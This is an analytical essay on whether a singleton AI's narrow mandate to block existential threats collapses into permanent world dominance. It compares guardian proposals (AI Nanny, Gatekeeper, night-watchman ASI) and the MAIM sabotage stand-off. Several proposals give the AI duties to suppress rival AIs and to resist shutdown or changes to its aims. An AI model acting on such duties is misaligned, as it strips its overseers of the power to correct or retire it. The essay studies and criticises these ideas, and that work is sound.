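# Does every singleton mandate reduce to keeping a permanent decisive strategic advantage?

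## Singletons, their mandates and the argument that reduces them to one function

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a tool for thinking about humanity's long-term future. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because a sufficiently advanced machine might hold such a position. Some propose building one with a narrow mandate, such as stopping anything that could wipe out humanity and otherwise leaving people alone. The reduction argument against these proposals is that an agent can stop every such threat only while nobody else is strong enough to overrule it, so it has to protect itself and keep everybody else weaker for as long as it works. The narrow mandate would then be the same as permanent dominance over the world.

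### Singletons and decisive advantages

According to Bostrom, a singleton can fend off anything that might destroy it or end its supremacy, whether the danger comes from inside or outside. It can also control the most important features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could interfere with it.

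The definition leaves open what form the agency takes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons without a ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same values, or a moral code whose followers favour one another might spread until joining is in everybody's interest. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which independent parties do damage that none of them could prevent alone.

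Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) pairs the singleton with the concept of a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a still higher bar, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents.

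A decisive strategic advantage need not last, and its holder need not use it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes Bostrom as writing that the leader in a fast race to superintelligence would have the "opportunity to parlay its lead into permanent control", which the leader might not take. JoshuaFox, a member of the reading group, suggested that the United States may have held a decisive advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb and chose not to exploit it. Lumifer, another member, doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942 than a few bombed cities. An anonymous commenter added that keeping domination would have been very hard. The reduction argument is about keeping an advantage, which is separate from gaining or using one.

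### A fire warden and her rivals

Suppose the residents of an apartment block appoint a fire warden. Her *mandate*, the job they give her as distinct from what she is able to do, is to prevent any fire that could burn the building down. Such a fire corresponds to an *existential threat*, which is anything that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The warden corresponds to a *blocker*, an agent or institution whose mandate is to stop existential threats. Her work of stopping fires, whatever their source, corresponds to *threat-blocking*.

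A man on the third floor could take the warden's keys and shut her out of the boiler room, however hard she resisted. To *override* a blocker is to make it fail at something it is trying to do, against its resistance. A *rival* is an agent outside the blocker's control that has, or could gain, the power to override it, so the man is the warden's rival. If she evicts residents who grow too strong for her, she practises *rival-prevention*. If she locks her own door, guards her hoses and refuses to let anyone talk her out of the job, she practises *self-defence*, which covers a blocker's existence, its aims and its means of action. In the building, fire-fighting, rival-prevention and self-defence are plainly three activities, since the residents could ask for the fire-fighting and forbid the evictions.

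The warden may be able to turn off the gas in any flat but have no say over rents. She then has a *limited veto*, the power to stop certain acts anywhere without the power to dominate in other matters. With a decisive strategic advantage, she could settle the rents, the tenancies and everything else even if all the residents united against her. The man on the third floor is a *benign rival* if he has no intention of starting a fire or hiding an arsonist. The residents might also replace the warden with a sprinkler system that puts out fires in every flat but doesn't stop the caretaker from closing the valve. The system would then be an *undefended blocker*, which stops threats to others but does not resist its own removal or correction.

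### Capacity and mandate

Every singleton, as defined in 2005, can hold off rivals, because an agency without that ability would not be a singleton. This part of the reduction argument is true by definition, so it should not count in the argument's favour. Being able to hold off rivals does not make it the singleton's job to do so. It remains open whether every mandate, however carefully worded, also gives the singleton the task of preventing rivals.

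Bostrom distinguishes the two. He describes a superintelligent machine that would be almost undetectable in people's daily dealings, a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions that guarantees security or carries out some other minimal task of government. He also warns against assuming that a singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. Some singletons would have that tendency, he writes, and others might not. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* also allows for a singleton that tolerates diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. One example it gives is a friendly AI that prevents the creation of unfriendly ones. That mandate would include a form of rival-prevention from the start, though only against rivals that mean harm.

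The 2005 definition requires control over taxation and territory, which creates a different problem for anyone who wants a narrow guardian. An agent that could stop engineered plagues everywhere, but do nothing else, would have a limited veto and would not be a singleton under that definition. The 2014 definition, in KatjaGrace's summary, drops the list of powers and requires only a single global agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, which is still a great deal of power. Whether a singleton with all that power can have a narrow job is therefore a separate question from whether something weaker could do the same job. Bostrom's enforcer suggests that a singleton can have a narrow job. Under the reduction argument, the answer to both questions is no, because the argument equates the job with keeping the power.

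In the reading group, the commenter diegocaleiro also proposed a singleton with narrow powers, able to counter abrupt changes in the course of evolution "and nothing else", and took this to be the original point of the concept. He thought such an agent would need much less than half of the world's economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had written a guest section for KatjaGrace's post, replied that a singleton of such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. Only the second objection bears on the reduction argument, since the first rests on a different view of evolution and of where the value of the future lies. If nobody can say what power over one kind of event would amount to when other agents are free to interfere, then the proposal describes an agent that could not be designed.

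### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reduction argument runs as follows.

1. Blocking every existential threat requires that no rival can override the blocker.
2. Any mandate gives the agent that holds it reason for self-defence.
3. Staying beyond override for as long as the mandate runs is a permanent decisive strategic advantage.
4. Functions that cannot be performed apart are one function.

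Therefore threat-blocking, rival-prevention and self-defence are one function, that of keeping a permanent decisive strategic advantage.

The first premise links blocking threats to preventing rivals, because a rival with the power to override the blocker could shelter a threat, and the blocker would then not be blocking every threat. The second adds self-defence, because an agent that is destroyed, reprogrammed or disarmed will not complete its task. The third names the resulting condition, and the fourth treats a set of connected activities as a single one.

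Three of the premises are claims of necessity. The first is about what blocking *requires*, so a single possible blocker that stops every threat even though a rival could override it would refute the premise. The third is a claim of identity, and it holds only if safety from override is the same thing as world domination and mandates never end. The fourth is a principle about how to count functions, and no discovery about machines could confirm or refute it.

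Properly stated, the second premise describes only a tendency. It rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. That range of goals may not include every possible goal, and an agent can have a reason to do something but a better reason not to. The first premise concerns only mandates to block threats, but Bostrom's list of uses for a singleton also includes preventing a wasteful race to colonise space and avoiding extreme inequality. The argument applies to a singleton with one of those jobs only through self-defence. The claim that *every* singleton mandate reduces to keeping a decisive advantage therefore depends on the second premise, which does not establish that every singleton would behave this way.

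Some writers avoid this difficulty by making stronger assumptions. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI, comes close to the reduction argument when it states that any established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress similarly powerful agents. The ability follows from the definition of a singleton, but the incentive depends on an assumption that any agent with a utility function (a ranking of outcomes that guides its choices) will try to gather resources and minimise threats to its values. This is instrumental convergence without exceptions, and the essay lists it among the assumptions it does not justify. The essay also concludes that singletons are always stable, whereas Bostrom wrote only that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies developed in the right way.

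### The exchange of 2014 on egoistic traits

Two members of the reading group argued about this in the comments on KatjaGrace's post, some years before large language models. TRIZ-Ingenieur complained that the theory of a singleton arising from a sudden jump in machine intelligence "intrinsically assumes egoistic AIs". Sebastian_Hagen disagreed, saying that even an AI whose goals concerned only other people would have good reason to take control, because staying in ultimate control helps an agent a lot if it wants to enforce a rule such as "no murder". He added that how much the singleton then uses its power over the rest of the world is "independent of that".

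TRIZ-Ingenieur accepted that an AI might have benevolent goals, including protecting humans from unfriendly AI, but kept a narrower version of the objection, that "strong egoistic traits are needed to remain superior to other upcoming AIs". He mentioned AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "global AI Nanny", an early proposal for a guardian, as a similar concept. He also asked whether people would accept such an AI making war on a secret project to develop an unfriendly one.

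Hagen's reply contains one of the plainest narrow mandates in this literature, to "let human development continue normally, except for blocking existential catastrophes". He wrote that an AI with that mandate would sabotage the secret project or contain its product. With a large enough head start in hardware, it could even wait until after the release. It could act against the machines without attacking any humans, and "containment" or "interdiction" would describe this better than "war".

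TRIZ-Ingenieur and Hagen disagree less than they seem to. An AI can guard its position without caring about itself, just as the warden may guard her keys purely for the residents' sake. If "egoistic traits" means only that an AI guards its position, TRIZ-Ingenieur is stating the second premise, and Hagen's point about unselfish goals doesn't refute it. They still differ on how strong the premise is, because TRIZ-Ingenieur writes that the traits are *needed*, while Hagen describes a tendency, in which control *helps a lot*.

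Hagen's claim of independence is also narrower than it appears, because a singleton could interfere very little in most of life and still have to interfere whenever a rival grows. Another member, SteveG, argued in the same discussion that a dominant AI would find it hard to clear the world of small competitors hiding in niches. Hagen answered that it could instead watch the others and step in only if they became too powerful, so long as there was a "predictable ceiling" on the power they could acquire. That ceiling would apply to every other agent, whatever its intentions, so it is a form of rival-prevention. Neither man offered more than a few paragraphs of informal reasoning, but Hagen was defending the light-handed singleton and still included the ceiling in his account of how it would stay in power.

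### What depends on the answer

A narrowly written mandate may not confer narrow power, because a decisive strategic advantage is useful for almost anything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of such an advantage could forcibly stop all other AI programs, by threats or by military action. The holder could use the same means to impose a religion or a tax. In the scenario that *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes, the world is at the whim of the AI that gains the advantage, and the value of the future depends on how well its builders aligned it. If the reduction argument is sound, a guardian with a one-line mandate would put people in the same position. The mandate would restrict what the guardian is supposed to do, but nothing outside the guardian could enforce the restriction.

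A bad singleton would also escape the corrections that a failed state faces, because they all depend on somebody outside its control. When a single state fails, Bostrom observes, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and reformers can copy more successful societies. If one of the four premises fails, however, the drafters of a mandate could look for a guardian that stops catastrophes and leaves in place the outsiders who might have to correct it.

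## How proposed guardian AIs list their functions

### Four guardians

The AI Nanny, which TRIZ-Ingenieur brought up in the 2014 exchange, has a written list of goals. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argued that advancing technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less and less money and skill. He thought nobody could halt this advance, and nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. He therefore proposed a more modest machine to keep the planet under control while people worked on the problem. It would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots.

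Goertzel lists seven goals for the Nanny. It should not change its own goals or rapidly change its own intelligence. It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals. It should stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals. It should hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

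None of Goertzel's seven goals for the Nanny is to prevent a catastrophe, although he proposes building it to "protect us from ourselves and our technology". An engineered plague would presumably fall under the goal about disease or the one about technologies that hinder the Nanny. He offered the list as a simplified sketch, so the omission may be an oversight.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a society without private property in which humans run their own affairs, and warns that its technology might eventually produce a superintelligence and end human control. His remedy is the Gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one. It would watch for attempts with the least intrusive surveillance it could devise. It might first spread ideas praising human self-determination. If some researchers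 continued, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing the memory of their progress from their brains and computers.

In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn (2017) summarizes Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario as one in which helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence are common. The Gatekeeper would guard only against the dangers that another superintelligence might bring. As long as nobody built one, it would not try to stop people from causing great suffering or even going extinct.

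Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI (making its aims ones that people can trust), wrote for a world in which that work has largely succeeded and the danger comes from elsewhere. Countries are racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the race could end in war. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes that a leading country or coalition build an ASI whose remit is limited to keeping world peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. He takes the name from the night-watchman state of the philosopher Robert Nozick, which protects people from violence and theft and dismantles militias that threaten its ability to do so. Neyman gives his night watchman seven responsibilities:

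1. Keep the peace, by preventing invasions, genocides, bioterrorism and similar catastrophes.
2. Observe the world closely enough to do this, with as little intrusion as possible.
3. Prevent competing ASIs, or audit them to make sure that they will not do anything the watchman would want to stop.
4. Protect its own integrity, by preventing attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the parties agreed on when they created it.
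5. Stop premature claims to space.
6. Prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as an authoritarian regime that uses AI to make itself permanent.
7. Prevent underhanded negotiating tactics, such as extortion.

National governments would still handle ordinary crime. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman concedes that China might not sign the treaty without an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, though he would regret including one.

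In 2005, Bostrom described a subtle enforcer with only one minimal task, such as guaranteeing security, and he did not divide that task into separate duties.

### The functions side by side

In the table below, a stated duty is one the author gives the guardian outright, and a derived duty is one the guardian has because that duty serves another.

| Proposal | Threat-blocking | Rival-prevention | Self-defence | Amendment or retirement |
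|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle enforcer (2005) | Stated duty, as one example of its job | Absent as a duty | Absent as a duty | Absent |
| AI Nanny (2011) | Stated duty, as its overall purpose but not in its list of goals | Derived duty in the list of goals; stated duty elsewhere in the article | Stated duty for its aims; derived duty for its means of action | Stated duty, to hand over control within 200 years |
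| Gatekeeper (2017) | Absent, except where the threat is another superintelligence | Stated duty, and its only goal | Derived duty, for its aims only | Absent |
| Night-watchman ASI (2025) | Stated duty | Derived duty | Stated duty, with an exception for agreed procedures | Stated, as a procedure for the major powers |

The designers list the functions separately but justify some of them by others. The subtle enforcer is the exception, because Bostrom gives it no duties besides its task. As a singleton it would be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, but he lists this as a power rather than a duty. He comes closest to describing the prevention of rivals when he discusses how a singleton might arise. He writes that an agency with a decisive technological lead *could* stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential for its security, but he does not say that the enforcer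 should do this.

The last column also varies within one author's work. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) allows for a Nanny that either delays superhuman AI or holds it back forever, so the handover is optional in this later version.

### Why the guardians restrain rivals

The Nanny's goal of preventing threatening technologies depends on its other goals, because it exists to protect them. It therefore applies to any technology that could interfere with those goals, whatever its makers intend. That would include a competing AI, and might include a cheap device for hiding from cameras, even though the device couldn't kill anybody. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, shortens the goal to preventing any technological development that would hinder the Nanny. This wording omits the other goals, which makes the rule look like plain self-defence.

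Elsewhere, the 2011 article makes superiority a goal in its own right. Critics had raised AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would seek resources and power much as humans do. Goertzel replied that the argument applies to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength. The Nanny would have no such competitors, since its goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. This is an odd defence against the charge of power-seeking, because the Nanny avoids a struggle for power only by having the goal of keeping the power it already has.

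Neyman is more direct about the connection. He wants the watchman to deal with competing ASIs because he considers them the biggest threat to its ability to keep the peace. Countries may want powerful AI of their own, so he asks the watchman to keep improving itself so that it can safely tolerate more powerful AI in other hands. Improving itself takes resources, which he suggests letting it earn in the world economy. A watchman whose remit is limited to world peace would therefore also grow, trade and supervise other people's AI research. Neyman expects it to be by far the most capable AI in existence, and adds that it "will make sure that the world stays that way" until someone amends or retires it.

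The Gatekeeper's only function is to stop rival superintelligences, and any protection from catastrophe is a side benefit. Tegmark expects some supporters to value it for that protection, since preventing a second superintelligence also prevents any harm it might have done.

Tegmark then considers adding a duty of protection. This produces a "protector god", a hidden superintelligence that looks after people while letting them feel in charge. It might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck. He likens it to Goertzel's Nanny in everything except the hiding, but this overlooks the Nanny's 200-year limit. The protector god might also hold back human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape notice. It would then be keeping its lead to stay hidden, a motive unrelated to blocking threats.

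### How the guardians protect themselves

None of the designers tells a guardian to value its survival for its own sake. Goertzel gives the Nanny a strong inhibition against changing its own aims, but it is less clear what it would do if people tried to change them. When critics suggested that it would not let anyone correct a mistake, Goertzel answered that this was a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relied on the Nanny's goal of listening to people who think it has misread its instructions, and admitted that it might misread that goal too. Another critic asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel's entire reply was "Oops." He doesn't instruct the Nanny to resist correction, but he accepts that correction may be impossible.

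Tegmark requires the Gatekeeper to keep its goal while it improves itself into a superintelligence. He gives no reason, but an obvious one is that a Gatekeeper with a different goal would stop preventing the creation of other superintelligences, so the table marks this duty as derived. He does not discuss whether the Gatekeeper would resist people who wanted to switch it off.

Neyman gives self-defence its own heading but does not justify it there. Earlier in the post, he gives a shorter list of three examples of the watchman's work. One is preventing actions that would take away its ability to protect the world, such as the construction of comparably powerful ASIs that are not aligned to it. In that list, stopping rivals is a form of self-defence, and both serve to protect the world. In the longer list, which describes the same watchman in more detail, stopping rivals and self-defence are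 separate responsibilities.

Neyman also considers dividing the work among several machines. One might guard against biological threats, another might prevent the deployment of unsafe AI, and another might negotiate between countries to prevent war. In a different version, one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision falls within the watchman's remit, and a third carries it out. He evidently thinks separate agents could perform some of the functions, but he does not say which of them would protect the arrangement as a whole.

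### Neyman's other duties and his readers' replies

Surveillance is a derived duty, because the watchman cannot stop a bioterrorist it has not noticed. It was also one of the duties that worried readers. One reader suggested AI inspectors whose memories people could wipe after each search, leaving only a report on forbidden weapons. Another replied that nobody should trust a claim that arbitrary searches serve only to stop bioweapons, because even an honest programme sets a precedent that others will be tempted to use. Wiping the inspectors' memories would limit what each one could leak, but would not stop a later government from changing what they look for.

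Neyman justifies the limits on claims to space separately. He imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives up its parts of Canada in return for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. He argues that people today would reject the treaty because the powers of 1700 could not speak for future generations and did not understand what they were giving away. He would therefore have the watchman stop a country such as Singapore from sending probes to settle a large share of the universe that it had bought with money or natural resources. This duty has little to do with keeping the watchman safe, but it may count as threat-blocking, since a bad division of the universe could permanently ruin humanity's future. Preventing the lock-in of an authoritarian regime may count for the same reason. The ban on extortion is harder to place under any of the three functions.

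One reader complained that Neyman had smuggled such extras into an otherwise simple idea and that no major power would accept them. The reader thought the rule about space was unnecessary because other countries would ignore an absurd old claim, as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them. The comparison is weaker when a country has already backed its claim with probes, which is what Neyman wants the watchman to prevent.

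Another reader had independently thought of a "Guardian AI", modeled on a science fiction AI that intervenes only to prevent other powerful, self-improving AIs. This is nearly the same as Tegmark's Gatekeeper. The reader thought the AI would probably also have to protect against bioweapons for humanity to survive, and that general peacekeeping would make the idea much thornier. This reader started with preventing rival AIs and added protection from other threats, while Neyman arrived at preventing rivals through peacekeeping.

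A critic of the whole plan argues that any such guardian would have to monitor AI, limit access to space, hold a credible monopoly on violence, and carry out enough surveillance to prevent "surprise attacks and overthrow attempts". The critic thus counts defence against overthrow as part of the basic job, and concludes that the guardian would come alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. These replies are brief and informal, so they show how readers understood the duties but do little to settle whether the duties are inseparable.

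### A decisive advantage on the list

A later proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), makes having a decisive strategic advantage one of the guardian's explicit duties. It develops a suggestion from a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a nightwatchman ASI. The guardian has to be on site because distant galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an act of aggression, and because some disasters, such as a physical process that destroys the universe, would leave nobody to punish the culprit.

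Each nightwatchman would prevent its colony from carrying out forbidden activities and from sending out probes without a nightwatchman on board. Forethought lists maintaining a decisive strategic advantage within the colony as a separate duty, which might include monitoring industrial build-up and making sure that any new ASI is either aligned to the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman's surveillance would have to detect attempts to disable it as well as attempts to build superweapons.

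The nightwatchman would hold its advantage in order to enforce a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought wants it to accept policy changes from legitimate authorities and otherwise let the colonists govern themselves. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only this narrow code.

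## Whether blocking every threat requires superiority over every rival

### From a guarantee to the exclusion of rivals

Forethought gives its nightwatchman the duty of maintaining a decisive strategic advantage. According to the reduction argument, a blocker would need that advantage even if nobody listed it as a duty. This claim combines two of the argument's premises. The first is that a blocker can stop every existential threat only if no rival can override it. The third is that remaining impossible to override amounts to having a permanent decisive strategic advantage.

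The argument for the first premise starts with a blocker that guarantees no existential threat will succeed, and a foreign state that could override it. The state could engineer a plague and keep the blocker out of the laboratory until the plague was ready. It could shelter a cult that was engineering one. Or it could first destroy the blocker's sensors and machines, leaving nothing to stop anyone's plague. Any of these would produce a catastrophe that the blocker could not stop, so its guarantee would be false, which means the guarantee can be true only if no such state exists.

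The derivation is valid only for an absolute guarantee. Such a guarantee has to hold whatever other agents decide to do, so it fails if a rival could override the blocker, even if the rival never would. But the blocker might fulfil a mandate to make catastrophes very unlikely even if a stronger but trustworthy state exists.

The derivation also applies only to threats that somebody could cause or protect. To deflect an asteroid, a blocker needs telescopes, rockets and enough warning. The asteroid won't hide or change course in response, and its mass and speed determine how hard the blocker has to push it. A supervolcano might be impossible to stop, but weakening other states wouldn't help. Rivals matter to asteroid defence only if they might sabotage the rockets or use similar ones to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and then the danger comes partly from them. A blocker with a mandate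 against natural threats alone would have to be able to stop those threats, and to stop other agents only if they interfered.

Finally, a guarantee to block every threat rules out only rivals that can stop the blocker from blocking. The man on the third floor may be richer, stronger and cleverer than the fire warden, but her guarantee holds as long as he cannot keep her away from the gas valve.

### Nozick's protective monopoly

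Political philosophy has a parallel derivation, which leads from the sale of protection to a monopoly on force. Robert Nozick, whose night-watchman state gave Neyman's proposal its name, set it out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to persuade anarchists that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He begins with people who have no government and who may each defend their own rights. The rest follows in five steps:

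1. People form groups to defend one another. Being permanently on call is a nuisance, so agencies begin to sell protection.
2. Clients of different agencies quarrel, and sometimes the agencies disagree about who is in the right. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients go over to the winner. If each wins close to its own base, clients move or switch until each agency has its own territory. If they are equally strong, they tire of fighting and agree to accept the decisions of a common judge.
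3. Whichever happens, almost everyone in a region ends up under one system, which Nozick calls the dominant protective association.
4. A few independents still enforce their own rights. The dominant agency announces that it will punish anyone who uses unreliable or unfair procedures against its clients. Others might claim the same right, but only the dominant agency has the strength to impose its own view of which procedures are reliable.
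5. This ban leaves some independents unable to protect themselves against the agency's clients. The agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to pay is to protect them too. It has then become a minimal state.

On this account, protection leads to dominance because its value depends on how strong the protector is compared with its rivals. The owner of the second-best car can still drive to work, but a client of the second-best protection agency may lose every dispute with a client of the best one. Similarly, a blocker's power to close a laboratory is of little use if the laboratory's owner can defeat the blocker.

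However, Nozick's fourth step justifies less exclusion than the reduction argument requires. His agency bans risky procedures but lets independents keep enforcing their rights if it considers their procedures reliable. Nozick also denies that anyone may stop people from joining an agency merely because it could become dominant. Under the reduction argument, the blocker would have to exclude any rival able to override it, however carefully that rival behaved.

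Other libertarians thought Nozick's derivation failed even as an account of the state. Murray Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, argued that equally strong agencies could send their disputes to arbitrators without merging, and that there could be hundreds of arbitrators with no unified judicial system above them. He also objected to the ban on risky procedures, because almost everything people do carries some risk to others and he saw no point at which an agency with this power would have to stop.

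The economist Tyler Cowen came closer to Nozick's conclusion in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). He argued that agencies that can agree to settle their disputes peacefully can also agree to shut out a newcomer, so their network of agreements could turn into a cartel with the powers of a state. David Friedman, another economist, replied that agencies would make these agreements in pairs, which would not give them the means to act as a cartel. The same disagreement arises over equally strong states that keep one another's AI projects in check.

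### Two definitions of decisive advantage

A blocker that no rival can override may still be unable to rule the world. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that enables world domination, while Takahashi defines it as having countermeasures to every move. Takahashi presents his definition as a more specific version of Bostrom's, but the two describe different abilities.

In noughts and crosses, a competent player can block every attempt to complete a row. If both players are competent, neither can win. Several agents can likewise all have countermeasures against one another, whereas only one can dominate the world.

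An agent dominates if it can bring about any outcome it might want, whatever the others do. It has effective countermeasures against a particular outcome if it can answer every move the others make in a way that prevents that outcome. Blocking is narrower than dominance because a blocker has to prevent only one kind of outcome, an existential catastrophe.

The argument for the first premise supports only the claim that the blocker needs countermeasures. It must be able to counter every engineered plague, every unsafe AI, and every attack on itself that would clear the way for one. It doesn't need the power to set taxes or redraw borders. Takahashi's wording covers moves of every kind, but the blocker needs only a restricted form of what he describes. A limited veto would be enough if it also covered attacks on the blocker. The third premise is therefore false as a claim of identity, because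 an agent could be impossible to override in the one thing it is trying to do and still be unable to conquer a peaceful neighbour.

A state could also dominate most of the world without being able to block every threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing the rivalry between states over advanced AI, describes two levels of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most matters but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. It might get its way on trade, territory and much else, but it could not stop a cornered rival from launching its missiles. With a "strategic monopoly", a state would upset the nuclear balance too and could do as it liked with its rivals.

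### How limited the veto can be

diegocaleiro, who proposed the singleton with narrow powers in the 2014 reading group, also disagreed with Christiano about the resources that an AI project would need. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest share of world output after becoming 10,000 times as productive. After a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. diegocaleiro thought that a small, well-chosen part of the economy might be enough, and gave the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere as an example. An agent that commanded those armies could settle a great many other questions as well, so his example does little to show that a specialist's power could stay narrow.

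Christiano doubts what a singleton with such limited powers would even mean. Part of the answer is that the outcome a limited veto prevents can be clear, such as the release of an engineered plague. The moves that the veto has to counter are harder to specify. A rival might cut off the blocker's electricity, buy up the firms that supply its chips, bribe its technicians or persuade voters to abolish it. None of these moves involves a plague, but any of them might leave the blocker unable to stop one. A veto that is narrow in what it prevents may therefore need countermeasures across much of the economy and politics.

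Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be sure that nobody could outwit it. For many problems, the computation required grows very quickly with the size of the problem, so extra computing power brings only a small gain. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much work, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power can see only three moves further. Spreading more machines around the world helps only up to a point, because signals take time to travel between them. A blocker with such a large lead in computing power could probably dominate the world, whether or not its mandate required it to. The two definitions would still differ in meaning but might apply to the same agents in practice.

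Takahashi's estimate is for an agent that must predict a whole open world, including its opponents. A blocker might need much less if every dangerous project depended on something scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making smuggled AI chips useless by designing chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh cryptographic signature. An agency that issued these signatures for every advanced chip in the world could halt any large AI project without an army, though it could not use them to seize territory. It would lose its veto as soon as a country could make its own advanced chips. To prevent that, the agency would have to control the factories too.

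*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, argues that competitors can use technologies that counteract an attempt at domination, and that these usually take less time to develop than the means to dominate. Such technologies would help a blocker protect itself, which seems to favour limited powers, but they would also help a rival protect a secret laboratory. To stop a project on someone else's territory, the blocker has to attack. If attack is easy for everyone, rivals can disable the blocker, and if defence is easy for everyone, they can shelter a threat. A single blocker can therefore guarantee to stop every threat only if attack is easy for it and hard for its rivals. That is a form of superiority, although it is confined to one kind of contest and might come from a treaty or the design of a chip.

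### Two powers that can disable each other's AI projects

Suppose the United States and China can each disable the other's most advanced AI projects, but neither can conquer the other. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already roughly the situation, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project.

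They describe a series of increasingly drastic measures. A state would begin with spying, perhaps by hacking the phones and office messages of AI researchers. It could then secretly sabotage a project, using insiders to tamper with the training data or hackers to disrupt the training so that the finished AI performed badly. Next it could openly attack the cooling systems or power stations of datacentres. If that failed, it could fire missiles at the datacentres, and as a last resort it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

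The other side would find it hard to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state should expect to lose its project if even one rival considers the risk unacceptable.

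In this example, both powers have a limited veto over advanced AI because each can counter the other's attempts to build a dangerous system. Neither has a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Like the two competent players of noughts and crosses, they show that an agent can stop a major threat from its strongest rival without being able to rule that rival.

However, neither power blocks every threat. Each could still start a nuclear war, because the new stand-off exists alongside the nuclear one. Sabotage between great powers would also do little to stop a terrorist with an engineered virus. Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to work poorly on terrorists, so they want states to stop them from obtaining advanced chips and dangerous AI models. The example refutes the third premise but does not challenge the first, since a power that cannot prevent its rival from starting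 a nuclear war cannot guarantee safety from all threats.

### Objections to the stand-off

A stand-off can serve as an alternative to supremacy only if it holds. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that one exists by default. For one to exist, every major power would have to believe that superintelligence is coming, that at least one other power believes this too and would attack any attempt to build it, and that the attack would either work or lead to total war. North Korea and other states have built nuclear weapons because they guessed correctly that nobody would do enough to stop them. Superintelligence is a much vaguer target than a bomb, so governments might not recognise it in time, or might prefer not to.

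He is also sceptical about sabotage itself. Developers keep backups, and it is unclear what a few months of delay would achieve. Human saboteurs will probably become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, and cyberattacks will become harder once developers take defence seriously. He still thinks governments should develop the ability to carry out the plan, but expects this to be difficult even with everyone's cooperation.

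*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM works only if the key parties already believe in it. It also predicts that any such regime will probably be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If a dangerous system one day needs only a modest building full of chips, rivals may not find it in time to sabotage it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what humans can.

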